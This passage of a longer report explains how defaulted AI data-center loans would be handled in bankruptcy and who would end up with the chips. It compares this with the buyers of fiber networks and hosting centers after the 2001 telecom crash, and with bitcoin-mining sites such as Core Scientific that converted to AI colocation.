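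The lenders will probably see the default coming, because on a loan like this they usually control the bank account into which the customer pays, and the vehicle must report its income regularly. If the vehicle misses an installment and still hasn't paid after a short grace period, the lenders can demand the whole $753 million at once. They often wait some weeks in exchange for a fee or more collateral, because the vehicle can't pay and a sale takes time to prepare.

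The lenders have a lien on the chips, which is a right to take and sell them if the vehicle doesn't repay the loan. State commercial law lets them do this without going to court first, as long as they take the chips peacefully and sell them in a commercially reasonable way. But the chips are in someone else's building and serving a customer, so removing them would cut off the income. Lenders therefore usually ask for a pledge of the vehicle's shares as well. Seizing the shares gives them control of both the chips and the customer's contract, and the customer may notice little change.

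The neocloud can stop both kinds of seizure by filing for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court oversees its debts. The filing triggers the automatic stay, an immediate ban on collecting debts from the bankrupt company or seizing its property.

The stay normally protects only companies that have filed for bankruptcy, so the parent's filing doesn't by itself shield the vehicle. Lenders try to keep the vehicle out of bankruptcy, typically by requiring an independent director to approve any filing, but this doesn't always work. When the shopping-mall owner General Growth Properties went bankrupt in 2009, it also put many of its project companies into bankruptcy, including some that could still pay their debts, and the judge refused to dismiss those cases.

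If the vehicle does file for bankruptcy, the lenders can ask the judge to lift the stay because their collateral is losing value while they wait. This argument is strong when the collateral is chips, which lose value quickly. A buyer who wants a 12% return would pay about $500 million for four more years of this cluster's income, but only about $396 million for three, so waiting costs the lenders almost $9 million a month. The cluster earns nearly $14 million a month after running costs, which is enough to compensate them and cover some of the legal fees. A cluster without customers couldn't compensate its lenders, and a judge would have much less reason to make them wait.

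### Which contracts survive

Chapter 11 lets a bankrupt company choose which of its leases and unfinished contracts to keep. To keep one, it has to make up the missed payments and show that it can meet its future obligations. It can also transfer most contracts to a buyer, even if the contracts forbid it. If it rejects a contract, the other side can claim damages, but usually as an unsecured creditor, who may get back very little.

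The neocloud has 120 days to decide whether to keep the lease on its hall, and must keep paying rent until it decides. The judge can add another 90 days, but after that only the landlord can grant more time. If the neocloud rejects the lease, the law caps the landlord's claim at roughly one year's rent or 15% of the remaining lease, whichever is larger, up to three years' rent. A landlord who could charge a new tenant more may be glad to get the hall back, but one whose tenant pays above the market rate will want the buyer of the chips to take over the lease, and may offer a discount.

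The customer's contract may be the vehicle's most valuable asset. If the customer pays more than the market rent, bidders will pay extra to get the contract with the chips. If the customer pays less, a buyer would rather take the chips without the contract and rent them to someone else. The customer would then lose computing power it had planned on and have only a claim for damages. It generally can't cancel just because its supplier has filed for bankruptcy, though it may be able to if the service fails.

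Customers who have paid in advance have the most to lose, because prepaying for a cluster amounts to an unsecured loan to its owner unless the customer has negotiated a lien. Waters reports that CoreWeave now asks for larger prepayments. Nebius is counting on customer prepayments to cover as much as 85% of its $40–45 billion spending plan for 2027.

### Bidding with the debt

The neocloud could try to persuade its lenders to accept less and let it keep operating. If they refuse, it will probably sell the cluster under court supervision. An initial bidder sets a minimum price in return for a fee if somebody outbids it. Other bidders then get some weeks to inspect the cluster before an auction, and the judge must approve the result. The buyer gets the cluster free of the old debts, which makes a court sale more attractive than a private one. The government may restrict foreign bidders.

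In the meantime the neocloud needs cash for wages and electricity. Whoever lends it this money typically insists on a deadline for the sale. The existing lenders often provide the money themselves, which gives them a good deal of control over the process.

At the auction, the lenders can also bid with the debt they are owed instead of cash, a right called credit bidding. In this case they could bid up to $753 million and pay cash only for claims that rank ahead of theirs and for arrears on the contracts they keep. If an outsider offers $500 million in cash and the lenders think the cluster is worth $550 million to them, they can take it by bidding slightly more than $500 million of their debt. If they think it is worth $450 million, they should let the outsider have it.

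Credit bidding gives some protection against a fire sale, meaning a forced sale at a price below what the asset would earn in its best use. It works only if the lenders are willing to own a cluster. A judge can also restrict it, for instance when other creditors dispute the lien.

Many of these lenders would be private credit funds, which make privately negotiated loans outside the banking system. Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts* notes that pension funds, insurers and university endowments supply most of the funds' money. These funds have no staff to run a data center, so they would probably put the chips in a new company and hire an operator, perhaps the same neocloud that had just failed.

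Mark McDonald of Gartner told Kulp that a failed neocloud's assets "don't go away" and would probably get a new owner and a new price. Ryan Hoffman of Credit Benchmark expects a typical restructuring, with little effect on customers. Hoffman's view is probably right for customers who pay the market rate or more, but too optimistic for those with below-market contracts or large prepayments.

### Whole or in pieces

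Most clusters will probably sell whole because they are worth more that way. The example cluster brings $500 million if it is sold running and in place. If the seller removed the servers and sold them separately, they might fetch 40% of their cost, or $400 million. Removal, testing and brokers' fees might take $40 million of that, and three months without income would cost another $41 million, leaving the lenders with about $320 million.

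Low rents don't necessarily change this. If rents halved everywhere, the running cluster would be worth much less, but so would the loose servers, because their buyers would have to rent them out in the same market. A break-up makes more sense when the trouble lies with the site or the way the loans are arranged:

- The landlord has a tenant with newer chips who will pay more for the same electricity, so the old chips have to leave.
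- The chips are still in their boxes, perhaps because the building isn't ready. Selling them elsewhere interrupts nothing.
- Different lenders have liens on different racks and can't agree on a joint sale.
- The company has run out of cash and ends up in Chapter 7, under which a trustee normally closes the business and sells what it owns.

Some financing vehicles own little besides chips. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes one backed by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. If the lease payments stopped, its chips would go up for sale, though the company using them might still keep them by making the highest bid.

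A half-built site is worse off than a running cluster because it has no income to pay for delays. Moody's *Power without delivery* warns that even a finished AI data center may earn nothing at first, because the electricity can arrive long after the building is complete. Mondaq's *The Financing Problem Behind the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) gives 24 to 72 months as a common wait for a US grid connection. A construction lender that takes over such a site must put in more money, or find someone who will, before it gets any back.

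### Lending less against each chip

In the summer of 2026, lenders would lend 80% of a chip's value. By late November they wanted to lend no more than 50–60%, according to Waters's account of Stanley Lee's remarks to Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast. The table compares loans at these percentages for chips that cost $100 million and later sell for $40 million. It assumes that the borrower defaults before repaying anything and ignores the cost of the sale.

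| Loan | Borrower's own money | Lender's loss | Loss as a share of the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $20 million | $40 million | 50% |
| $60 million | $40 million | $20 million | 33% |
| $50 million | $50 million | $10 million | 20% |

The lender's position improves as the borrower repays. With five equal yearly payments and 10% interest, an $80 million loan falls below $40 million after three payments, and a $60 million loan does so after two. A $50 million loan falls to $42 million after the first payment, so the lender is nearly safe within a year if the chips still sell for 40% of their cost.

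Lending ratios also affect who ends up with the hardware. A lender owed $80 million on chips worth $40 million bears the whole loss from a bad sale, so it may prefer to take the chips and wait for a better price. A lender owed $30 million on the same chips gets all its money back from any reasonable cash offer and has little reason to keep them. Stricter lending should therefore mean fewer defaults and more sales to outside buyers. But it won't change loans neoclouds took out earlier on easier terms, which are the most likely to default in an early bust.

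Some loans also last longer than the customer contracts meant to repay them. Schmedders points out that one CoreWeave loan runs about 24 months longer than the company's average customer contract. For those two years, repayment depends on what customers will pay for used chips. Lenders have tried to avoid other risks by choosing the customer carefully. In late November, Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG were arranging a $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave, secured by GPUs and tied to a contract with Meta. Waters describes this as lending against Meta's credit.

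### Contracts that name the next holder

Meta's leases at Hyperion can run to 2049, but Meta has the option to leave every four years. If it left, the campus would go up for sale, and Meta would have to make up the difference if it sold for less than an agreed floor. When Meta announced the venture in October 2025, it said that this promise, called a residual value guarantee, covered the first 16 years of operations and that the payment was capped.

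Suppose the floor is $20 billion and the best offer is $13 billion. Meta pays the missing $7 billion, provided the cap is at least that high, and the lenders do as well as if the campus had sold for $20 billion. The buyer gets the buildings and their power and cooling equipment, but not the servers, which Meta owns and could take elsewhere.

The guarantee also gives Meta a reason to stay. Leaving at a renewal date makes sense only if

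rent saved > value of using the campus + payment under the guarantee.

If four years' rent came to $10 billion and leaving would cost $7 billion, Meta should stay unless it expected less than $3 billion of use from the campus in that time. A bust would make the campus less useful to Meta, but it would probably also lower the sale price, which would raise the cost of leaving. Hyperion is therefore unlikely to reach the market while Meta can pay its bills, unless the shortfall is far above the cap.

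Nvidia has a different kind of agreement with CoreWeave, a promise to buy its unsold computing capacity through 2032. Such a promise, in which a stronger company agrees to buy unsold capacity or cover another company's payments, is called a backstop. Chicago Booth puts the deal at $6.3 billion, about 13% of CoreWeave's debt at the end of September 2026. Spread over 2025 to 2032, that is roughly $1 billion a year, about as much as CoreWeave expects to pay in interest in the fourth quarter of 2026 alone. The backstop could lead Nvidia to use some of the unsold chips, but it couldn't support the whole company through a slump.

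The backstop may not survive a bankruptcy. A bankrupt company can usually keep a contract under which someone buys its services, and can transfer it to whoever buys the business. But it can't keep a contract under which someone promised to lend it money or provide similar financial support. Nvidia could argue that its promise to buy whatever nobody else buys counts as financial support, and a judge might have to decide.

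Nvidia has also guaranteed lease obligations for partners, which helps the landlord more than the lenders. The automatic stay normally protects the bankrupt tenant but not its guarantor, so the landlord could demand the rent from Nvidia straight away. Nvidia would then want somebody to use the hall full of chips it was paying for, so it might support a bidder who agreed to take over the lease, or it might look for a new tenant itself.

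In its results of November 17, 2026, Nvidia cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion and added new conditions. According to the filing, quoted by Waters, the commitments now take effect only if the neocloud finds financing for the equipment, gets the capacity running and has Nvidia accept it. A finished cluster without customers still needs someone to pay for it, so Waters goes too far in concluding that Nvidia will support a project only once it no longer needs support. But the conditions do leave the construction lenders with the risk that a site is never finished. Nvidia's money is now much more likely to help the present owner keep a running cluster than to rescue a half-built one.

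Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR planned to provide much more support by raising $500 billion to lend to Nvidia's customers. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) calls the plan an admission that AI spending has outgrown what customers can finance in ordinary ways. The plan had not produced a completed loan by November 13, according to a New York Times report that Waters cites, and lenders complained that Nvidia's offer to cover 25% of a deal left them too exposed. If Nvidia absorbed the first $20 million of losses on the $80 million loan in the table, and the chips sold for 40% of their cost, the other lenders would still lose $20 million of their $60 million.

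### When the same customer is behind many loans

Several data-center owners may get into financial trouble at once, because separate financing vehicles often depend on the same few customers. Meta also owns 20% of a data-center venture in El Paso, Texas, and BlackRock's funds own the rest. A vehicle called Sopaipilla raised about $12.5 billion in bonds for the venture. Schmedders notes that when the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for the vehicles behind both El Paso and Hyperion. An investor who had bought both sets of bonds to spread the risk would still have depended mostly on Meta's ability to pay.

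In a November 2026 working paper, Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su tried to measure this kind of dependence by mapping the financing obligations outstanding in mid-2026 among AI companies whose contracts link their payments. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread across companies* that existing exposures had substantial equity cushions, so shareholders would absorb a good part of any losses before lenders did. The cushions are thinner in the paper's model of further expansion, where debt pays for nearly 60% of the modeled construction.

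The researchers then simulated a future with low productivity twice, once with missed payments spreading among the key firms through their links and once without. Private losses were about 30% lower without the spread, so in this model the links add about 43% to the losses that would have happened anyway (30 divided by 70). This is a large effect, but most of the damage comes from the disappointing economy. Such a test does not estimate how likely the scenario is, according to the article in Market Business News.

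In November 2026 the European Central Bank warned that AI debt was tying parts of the financial system together, so that several investments could lose value at once if confidence faltered. Schmedders adds that a big customer could trigger such losses just by cutting its spending plans, without defaulting. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, uses the term "shadow borrowing" for arrangements like Hyperion's, which keep most of the debt off the hyperscaler's books.

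The US Federal Reserve estimated in its November 2026 stability report that the largest AI companies' long-term contracts, lease commitments, residual value guarantees and similar obligations had a maximum face value of more than $3 trillion. *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes Fed governor Michael Barr as saying that many of these obligations indirectly support projects involving companies with weaker credit. Much of the $3 trillion is ordinary future spending on electricity and computing, and companies pay nothing on a guarantee if the asset holds its value, so the total isn't a forecast of losses.

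Commitments from customers also help AI companies borrow. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), a working paper, calls them "quasi-credit" because they raise a company's value, which lets it borrow and build more. If investors start to doubt the commitments, the company's value can fall, leaving it able to borrow and build less. Some commitments are easy to doubt, such as Lambda's largest agreement with Nvidia, worth about $34.9 billion, which, according to Waters, either side can now end.

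The economist Jason Furman thinks an AI bust probably wouldn't become a financial crisis like the one in 2008, because people are already worried and the worst crises tend to start with assets that people consider completely safe (*Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, 2026). The scenario in the stress test that Chicago Booth describes also looks unlike 2008, because the investors who would take the first losses are mostly outside the regulated banking system. The test still finds possible losses of up to $140 billion. Outsiders can't easily check such estimates, because banks and private funds provide most data-center loans and publish little about them, according to earlier work by Van Nieuwerburgh reported in The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026).

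A bust could change who gets the hardware even if it never threatened the banks. A private credit fund with one failed neocloud borrower can take over the cluster and wait for rents to recover, but a fund with ten may not be able to wait. Social Europe notes that commercial banks lend to these funds against their loan portfolios. If those loans lost value and the banks wanted some of their money back, the fund might have to sell its clusters while other funds were selling theirs.

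## Who ended up with the fiber and hosting centers after 2001?

Dozens of telecom companies had to sell their networks at about the same time in the early 2000s. In the late 1990s they had buried fiber-optic cable across the United States and laid more under the oceans, much of it with borrowed money. Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* reports that more than 60 of them had gone bankrupt by 2002. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) repeats an estimate by Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies internet traffic, that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and $50 billion elsewhere.

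A fiber strand carries data only after a company attaches lasers and other equipment to its ends. Engineers call a strand in use "lit" and an unused one "dark." After the crash, most of the new strands were dark.

### Why carriers laid so much

Builders and their investors believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by more than 12 each year. Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* traced the claim to UUNet, a subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but after that it roughly doubled each year. People familiar with UUNet said it routinely counted its network's capacity as traffic.

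Simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* starts with the 15 terabytes a month that the main US network carried at the end of 1994 and doubles it every three months. At that rate, traffic would have reached 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, or a constant 5 megabits per second for every American internet user. Most of them still had dial-up modems, which were about ninety times slower. Odlyzko estimated that actual traffic in December 2000 was 20,000–35,000 terabytes.

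A company could forecast demand realistically and still be hurt by rivals that believed the false forecast. According to *Re: The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Odlyzko, 2023), Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic, correctly planned for demand to double each year. But it wrongly assumed that competitors would struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. Competitors got all three, and the price of Global Crossing's main product collapsed.

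Credit was easy to get, and a 1996 law required cities to accommodate any company that wanted to lay cable. In 2000, Seattle issued 1,126 permits to dig up its streets, and more than 30 companies ended up with cable there, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets*. Building a network could cost $1 million a mile or more.

Most of that money went into digging and rights of way. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) explains that fiber was a small part of the cost, so carriers buried cables with up to 432 strands and left spare ducts beside them. Burying too many strands was cheaper than digging again, so some of the unused, or "dark", fiber was deliberate.

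Better equipment then increased how much each strand could carry by sending many colors of light through it at once. Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of US long-distance fiber grew fivefold and the potential capacity of each strand grew a hundredfold, so total potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Demand grew only about fourfold, partly because 90% of it in 1997 was phone calls and private business lines, which grew more slowly than internet traffic.

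### How much was dark

The best-known figure for the low point, 2.7%, seems to be the share of potential capacity that carriers had equipped, not the share of strands in use. Dreazen attributes it to the research firm TeleGeography and describes it as the share of installed fiber in use. But MyBroadband's *How far behind are we?*, summarizing TeleGeography's research, says that the cables into New York could have carried 818.2 terabits per second with equipment on every strand, and that carriers had installed enough equipment for 22.6, or 2.8%.

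Estimates of other quantities were much higher. The ones below come from Laser Focus World, Hardy's *Is too much fiber not enough?* (2002), and Channel Futures (2001).

| Measure | Estimate | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|
| Strands lit, US carriers | 35% | Merrill Lynch |
| Strands lit, 22 routes between US cities | 22% | TeleChoice |
| Strands lit, long-distance networks | 10% | TeleGeography |
| Potential capacity lit, Europe | 1.8% | TeleGeography |
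| Potential capacity lit, into Chicago | 1.3% | TeleGeography |
| Average traffic as a share of equipped capacity, US | 10.7% | Merrill Lynch |

At the low point, carriers had probably lit 10–35% of their strands but only 1–3% of the capacity those strands could have provided. Both ranges are uncertain because carriers kept their data secret and some estimators had an interest in the answer. For example, TeleChoice, a consultancy that denied there was a general glut, had the fiber owner Williams Communications as its top telecom client, according to Photonics Media's *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001).

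The equipped part of the network was much less empty than the headlines suggested. Carriers have to build for the busiest hour, and average use had been only about 15% in the late 1980s, according to Merrill Lynch's analysts in Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001). The fiber maker OFS Fitel multiplied the 10.7% average by 10 to allow for peaks, got 107%, and predicted a shortage by the winter of 2002, but no general shortage came. Merrill Lynch thought that peaks were only five or six times the average, which would leave more than a third of the equipped capacity free even at the busiest times.

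### What the buyers paid

Some networks sold for less than a tenth of what they had cost.

| Network | Cost or earlier value | Sale | Buyer | What the buyer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSINet's main US operations | No reliable figure | $10 million, 2002 | Cogent | Kept them |
| 360networks' Atlantic cable | $770 million at its peak | $17 million, 2003 | Columbia Ventures | Expanded the business, sold it in 2017 |
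| Global Crossing | Nearly $4 billion to build | $250 million for 61.5%, 2003 | ST Telemedia | Sold out to Level 3 in 2011 |
| Tyco's undersea network | About $3 billion to build | $130 million, 2005 | VSNL | Kept it |

Global Crossing's creditors lost money by holding out. In May 2002 they turned down $750 million for 79% of the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing to Be Sold at Bargain-Basement Price*. By August they had accepted $250 million for 61.5%. The implied price of the whole company fell from about $950 million to about $410 million in less than three months, though the terms of the two offers differed. The company had owed $12.4 billion when it went bankrupt, and its network had cost nearly $4 billion, as Light Reading's *Global Crossing Moves Along* estimates from its filings.

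One of the two bidders later withdrew, leaving the entire stake to ST Telemedia, which belonged to an arm of Singapore's government. The purchase closed in December 2003 after a long security review. Even without its old debts, Global Crossing was still losing money. "We are burning cash, but far, far less than before," its chief executive said, according to UPI (2003). ST Telemedia had to put in more money before Level 3, another fiber carrier, bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion including debt.

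VSNL, an Indian phone company in the Tata group, bought Tyco's 60,000-kilometer undersea network, which linked North America, Europe and Asia, for about 4% of what it cost to build. The purchase made VSNL one of the three leading sellers of undersea capacity, along with Global Crossing and Reliance, another Indian company, which had bought the bankrupt cable owner FLAG Telecom. In *VSNL Buys Tyco's Subsea Network*, Le Maistre quotes an analyst who warned that the low price wouldn't guarantee a profit, because undersea cables are expensive to maintain and capacity was selling for very little. VSNL, now called Tata Communications, could send its own customers' traffic over the network, and it kept the network.

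The price of the Atlantic cable comes from a BusinessWeek article that a reader reposted under Le Maistre's report. Columbia Ventures, a private investment company, owned the cable for 14 years and built a newer one beside it before selling the business.

PSINet was one of the first commercial internet providers. Cogent, a young rival, raised its bid from $7 million to $10 million and bought PSINet's US customers, most of its US network and three hosting centers (Carlson 2002, *Cogent Awaits OK to Buy ISPs Assets*; Light Reading 2002, *Washington court OKs Cogent Communications' acquisition of PSINet's US assets*). Cogent's payment was a very small part of the approximately $475 million PSINet had available to pay creditors (Mark 2002, *Court Approves Final PSINet Breakup*).

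### Who kept the networks and who sold them on

Cogent had bought 13 companies by late 2004, according to Light Reading's *Cogent Buys Piece of Verio*. It moved spare equipment from its American purchases to a network it had acquired in Europe. In Germany it took over fiber that had had two other owners since its builder, Carrier1, became insolvent, according to Converge Digest's *Cogent acquires Carrier1 network assets*. One of those owners, Symposium Omega, had raised $19.5 million from investors and merged with Cogent, so Cogent got money along with the fiber.

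But Cogent didn't own the long-distance fiber under its American network. According to the company history *Cogent Communications Group Inc*, Cogent had leased more than 12,400 miles of dark fiber routes from Williams in a deal worth $215 million. Williams went bankrupt in 2002 and became WilTel. The investment company Leucadia took control of WilTel and sold it in 2005 to Level 3, which became Cogent's lessor.

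Level 3 had nearly failed too. Its shares had lost more than 95% of their value when a group led by Warren Buffett invested $500 million in 2002. The investment helped Level 3 buy weaker rivals. Besides WilTel and Global Crossing, it bought the internet carrier Genuity in 2003 and two fiber owners, ICG in 2006 and Broadwing in 2007.

The phone company CenturyTel started smaller, with a $38 million bid in early 2003 for the network of Digital Teleport, a bankrupt regional fiber company (InternetNews, *CenturyTel Bids $38M for Digital Teleport's Network*). It later renamed itself CenturyLink. In 2011 it bought Qwest, which had built one of the big national networks, and in 2017 it bought Level 3. These purchases put much of the long-distance fiber from the boom under one owner, now called Lumen.

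Google was looking for dark fiber by early 2005, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Planning to Build A Global Fiber Optic Network?* (2005) reported that it was advertising for people to negotiate the contracts. The journalist Om Malik found that it had been buying quietly for about a year, at "pennies on the dollar" according to WNYC Studios' *A Superhighway of One's Own*. Google didn't publish what it paid or how much it bought. A Google executive said in Data Center Knowledge's *Google* (2006) that the fiber was for connecting its data centers, though many people had guessed that it wanted to become an internet provider.

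Buyers with their own traffic, such as VSNL, Cogent and Google, tended to keep the fiber because it lowered their costs immediately. Financial owners eventually needed to sell. Leucadia found a buyer within three years, while ST Telemedia took about eight and Columbia Ventures fourteen. Carriers bought most of these networks.

### The hosting centers changed hands more often

Exodus Communications resembled today's data-center owners more closely than the fiber companies did. It ran buildings with power, cooling and network connections where other companies kept the servers for their websites. In September 2000 it agreed to buy a rival, GlobalCenter, for $6.5 billion in shares. Those shares were worth $1.95 billion when the deal closed four months later, according to WordDisk's *Exodus Communications*. Exodus went bankrupt in 2001.

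The British phone company Cable & Wireless bought most of Exodus's business in early 2002. The Los Angeles Times' *Cable & Wireless to Buy Exodus Assets, Contracts* (2001) gave the price as $850 million, but the final figure was $750 million. Cable & Wireless could choose which centers to take, and IT World Canada reported that the company wanted 26 of the 44 in operation and four more that were equipped but not yet open. It did not take the other 18 operating centers or their leases.

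Cable & Wireless had started to withdraw from the US by the end of that year, and its American subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in December 2003. An affiliate of the investment firm Gores had already agreed to pay between $50 million and about $125 million, according to a court filing by Cable & Wireless USA. Seven bidders took part in the auction the next month. Savvis, a network and hosting company, won by offering $155 million in cash and agreeing to take over about $12 million of liabilities, according to Converge Digest's *SAVVIS to acquire Cable Wireless America* (2004). It got 15 data centers, a large internet network and thousands of business customers.

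| Year | Buyer | What it bought | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Cable & Wireless | 30 Exodus centers and their customers | $750 million |
| 2004 | Savvis | 15 centers, network and customers | $155 million |
| 2011 | CenturyLink | All of Savvis | About $2.5 billion |
| 2017 | Investors led by BC Partners | CenturyLink's data centers, renamed Cyxtera | About $2.2 billion |
| 2024 | Brookfield | Most of the bankrupt Cyxtera | $775 million |

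Cable & Wireless paid about $25 million for each Exodus center, and Savvis paid about $10 million each, with a network included. Cable & Wireless, the first buyer after the crash, thought it was getting a bargain and lost most of its money. Prices in later sales cover many buildings that never belonged to Exodus, so they don't show what the Exodus centers were worth. But the business that absorbed those centers has now been through three bankruptcies, and there was demand for the sites each time.

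Property investors did better than operators. Savvis planned to transfer its right to buy five of the centers to Du Pont Fabros, a property developer that later specialized in data centers. GI Partners, a private equity firm, bought about twenty data centers and similar buildings from bankrupt or distressed owners, some with tenants and others with space to fill. It used them to create Digital Realty, which went public in 2004 and became one of the world's largest data-center landlords. Savvis was one of its biggest early tenants. In 2017, Digital Realty bought Du Pont Fabros's successor for $7.6 billion including debt.

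A landlord like Digital Realty didn't depend on any one hosting company and didn't own the servers. If a tenant failed, the landlord still had a building with power and cooling that it could rent to someone else. Operators such as Exodus still owed money on debts and long leases after their customers, many of them internet startups, had disappeared.

### How long the glut lasted and who gained

Dreazen reported that bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% in each of the two years before mid-2002, or almost 88% in total. Anyone already connected to the long-distance networks could benefit, including large companies, website owners and smaller carriers.

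Small businesses often couldn't get a fiber connection. Crews had opened the street outside one Seattle hair salon 28 times since 1990, but the salon still had no fiber. Extending a line a few hundred feet from the street to a building could cost $200,000, and lower bandwidth prices made that cost harder to recover. Gerald Faulhaber of the Wharton School complained in Knowledge at Wharton that builders had laid fiber where it was cheap to lay instead of where it would get traffic.

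Universities benefited from the glut. A group of them founded National LambdaRail in 2003, took long leases on dark fiber between US cities, and lit it with their own equipment to move research data. It closed in 2014. According to survey results in Communications of the ACM, the share of American research institutions with a dark fiber link to their internet provider rose from 29% in 2005 to 47% in 2011. The share rose from 30% to 54% among public institutions and from 26% to 35% among private ones. Some of these links were new, so the increase isn't all due to fiber left over from the boom.

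The glut had begun to shrink by 2006, when Techdirt's *Expensive Dark Fiber Becoming Cheap Lit Fiber* mentioned talk of new cables across the Pacific. Construction in the US took longer to recover. Companies installed about 19 million miles of fiber there in 2011, the most since 2000.

Odlyzko's growth figures suggest a similar length of time. If demand had doubled every year after 2001 and potential capacity had stayed the same, demand would have needed seven years to close the 125-fold gap. At the 1997–2001 rate, with total demand doubling every two years, it would have needed fourteen. The true figure probably lies between the two, because the fast-growing internet accounted for more of the total every year. But carriers never lit some of the strands. Odlyzko's impression in 2023, from talking to people in the industry, was that much of the fiber from around 2000 stayed dark because better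 fiber came along.

### Did the bust build the modern internet?

Techdirt made an early version of the now popular claim that later companies could use infrastructure built during a reckless boom for a small fraction of its original cost. Google's data-center links and Cogent's low-priced internet service are good examples. VSNL bought a worldwide network for less than a single new ocean cable can cost.

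Cheap capacity doesn't seem to have made internet traffic grow faster, though. Odlyzko found that even dramatic upgrades to the Swiss university network's transatlantic link didn't push its traffic growth above about 100% a year. According to an analyst in Laser Focus World, US traffic growth slowed from about 100% in 2001 to 85% in 2002, while prices were collapsing. People could use more bandwidth only as they got faster home connections and new things to do with them, which the glut of long-distance capacity didn't provide.

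The bust made the internet cheaper to run and helped some companies that might have failed at normal prices. Light Reading's *Cogent Buys the Boss's Network* (2004) reported that Cogent was worth only $21 million on the stock market in early 2004, when its chief executive admitted that it was struggling to survive. But it is hard to argue that the modern internet owes its existence to the bust.

Millions of people and thousands of companies used the cheaper bandwidth, but a few carriers and a few very large users ended up owning the long-distance networks. A startup could benefit from the glut by paying a monthly bill, without buying any cable. Access to AI hardware could spread in the same way if a handful of new owners competed to rent it out.

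### Where chips differ from fiber

Owners can keep unused fiber until demand returns. Hardy reported that carriers in 2002 expected a new cable to last 25 or 30 years in engineering terms, though they might replace it after 10 or 15. An unused strand needs no electricity, and new equipment at its ends can raise its capacity many times. An accelerator, by contrast, loses value quickly even when switched off. Better software can get more out of it, but its maximum arithmetic speed is fixed at the factory. A buyer who stored H100s for seven years would have to compete with several newer generations when renting them out.

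Most of the money spent on a fiber route went into the trench, and surplus strands were nearly free. In an AI data center, about two-thirds of the money goes into chips and the equipment around them, and each extra thousand chips costs about as much as the thousand before. If demand took seven years to return, most of the original investment in a fiber route could still be useful, while most of the investment in a data center would probably be lost.

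Fiber, like chips, can become obsolete while it still works, so the two differ only in degree. The first fiber-optic cable across the Atlantic, TAT-8, went out of service in 2002 because its total capacity was a small fraction of what one color of light could carry on a newer cable. An executive at Broadwing told Hardy that he expected to move to different strands to use new technology long before he had filled the ones he was using.

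The ducts lasted better than the fiber inside them. Carriers commonly laid four ducts and filled only one, according to Odlyzko, and at least some later ran better fiber through the empty ones. The land, the building and the power connection are the equivalent for an AI data center. Exodus's history suggests that such sites can stay in use through several owners and many generations of computers.

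Electricity connections are much scarcer than they were in 2002, so a site that already has one should sell for more this time. But some AI campuses may sell for less, because they are far from any city and suit only a few very large customers. Exodus's centers were mostly in or near big cities, where many kinds of tenants wanted space.

Old telecom buildings still attract buyers. In 2022 Cogent agreed to buy Sprint's old long-distance business from T-Mobile for $1, and T-Mobile promised to buy $700 million of services from Cogent. IEEE ComSoc's *T-Mobile sells Sprint wireline business to Cogent for $1* notes that the purchase would let Cogent replace the long-distance network it was leasing. Cogent has since been turning some of Sprint's former switching sites into data centers.

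The AI boom has also brought back demand for dark fiber. In July 2026 Verizon announced that Google would pay it more than $1 billion for fiber to connect data centers, and said it expected similar deals worth several billion dollars by the end of the year. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks* (2026), Google already has more than two million miles of lit fiber. Verizon plans to use existing cable where possible and dig new routes elsewhere.

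## What happened to failed crypto-mining sites and China's idle AI data centers?

The old Exodus buildings stayed in the hosting business through every change of owner, but many bitcoin-mining sites have switched to another industry. Miners need a lot of cheap electricity in one place, so by 2022 they had secured land, substations and power contracts that AI companies would soon want.

### Core Scientific becomes a landlord

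Bitcoin lost about three-quarters of its value between November 2021 and the end of 2022, and many miners that had borrowed to expand couldn't repay their loans. Core Scientific, one of the largest miners in the United States, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022. It kept mining under court protection and left bankruptcy in January 2024. That June it agreed to house GPUs for CoreWeave under a long contract, and it came to serve OpenAI through CoreWeave, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews.

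Colocation of this kind provided 11% of Core Scientific's revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 92% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Core Scientific's AI Business Now Accounts For 92% Of Its Total Revenue*. Core Scientific (2026) reported that it was by then billing customers for 485 megawatts. According to the newsletter inbitcoinwetrust, the quarter's $215.4 million of colocation revenue included $57.6 million for electricity passed on at cost and $157.3 million in fees for using the facilities, or about $1.4 million a year per megawatt. The company's own mining brought in $12.3 million and cost $19.8 million, including wear on the machines.

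The conversion took years, even with a committed customer. Mining machines work independently, while AI clusters need fast connections between servers and cooling for densely packed racks. CoreWeave has estimated that a cluster of 32,000 GPUs could need about 600 miles of fiber cable. In November 2026, almost two and a half years after the first contract, about 100 megawatts of CoreWeave's space was still going through final checks, according to CryptoPotato's *Core Scientific to Exit Bitcoin Mining by 2027*. Core Scientific planned to stop mining by December, four years after it filed for bankruptcy.

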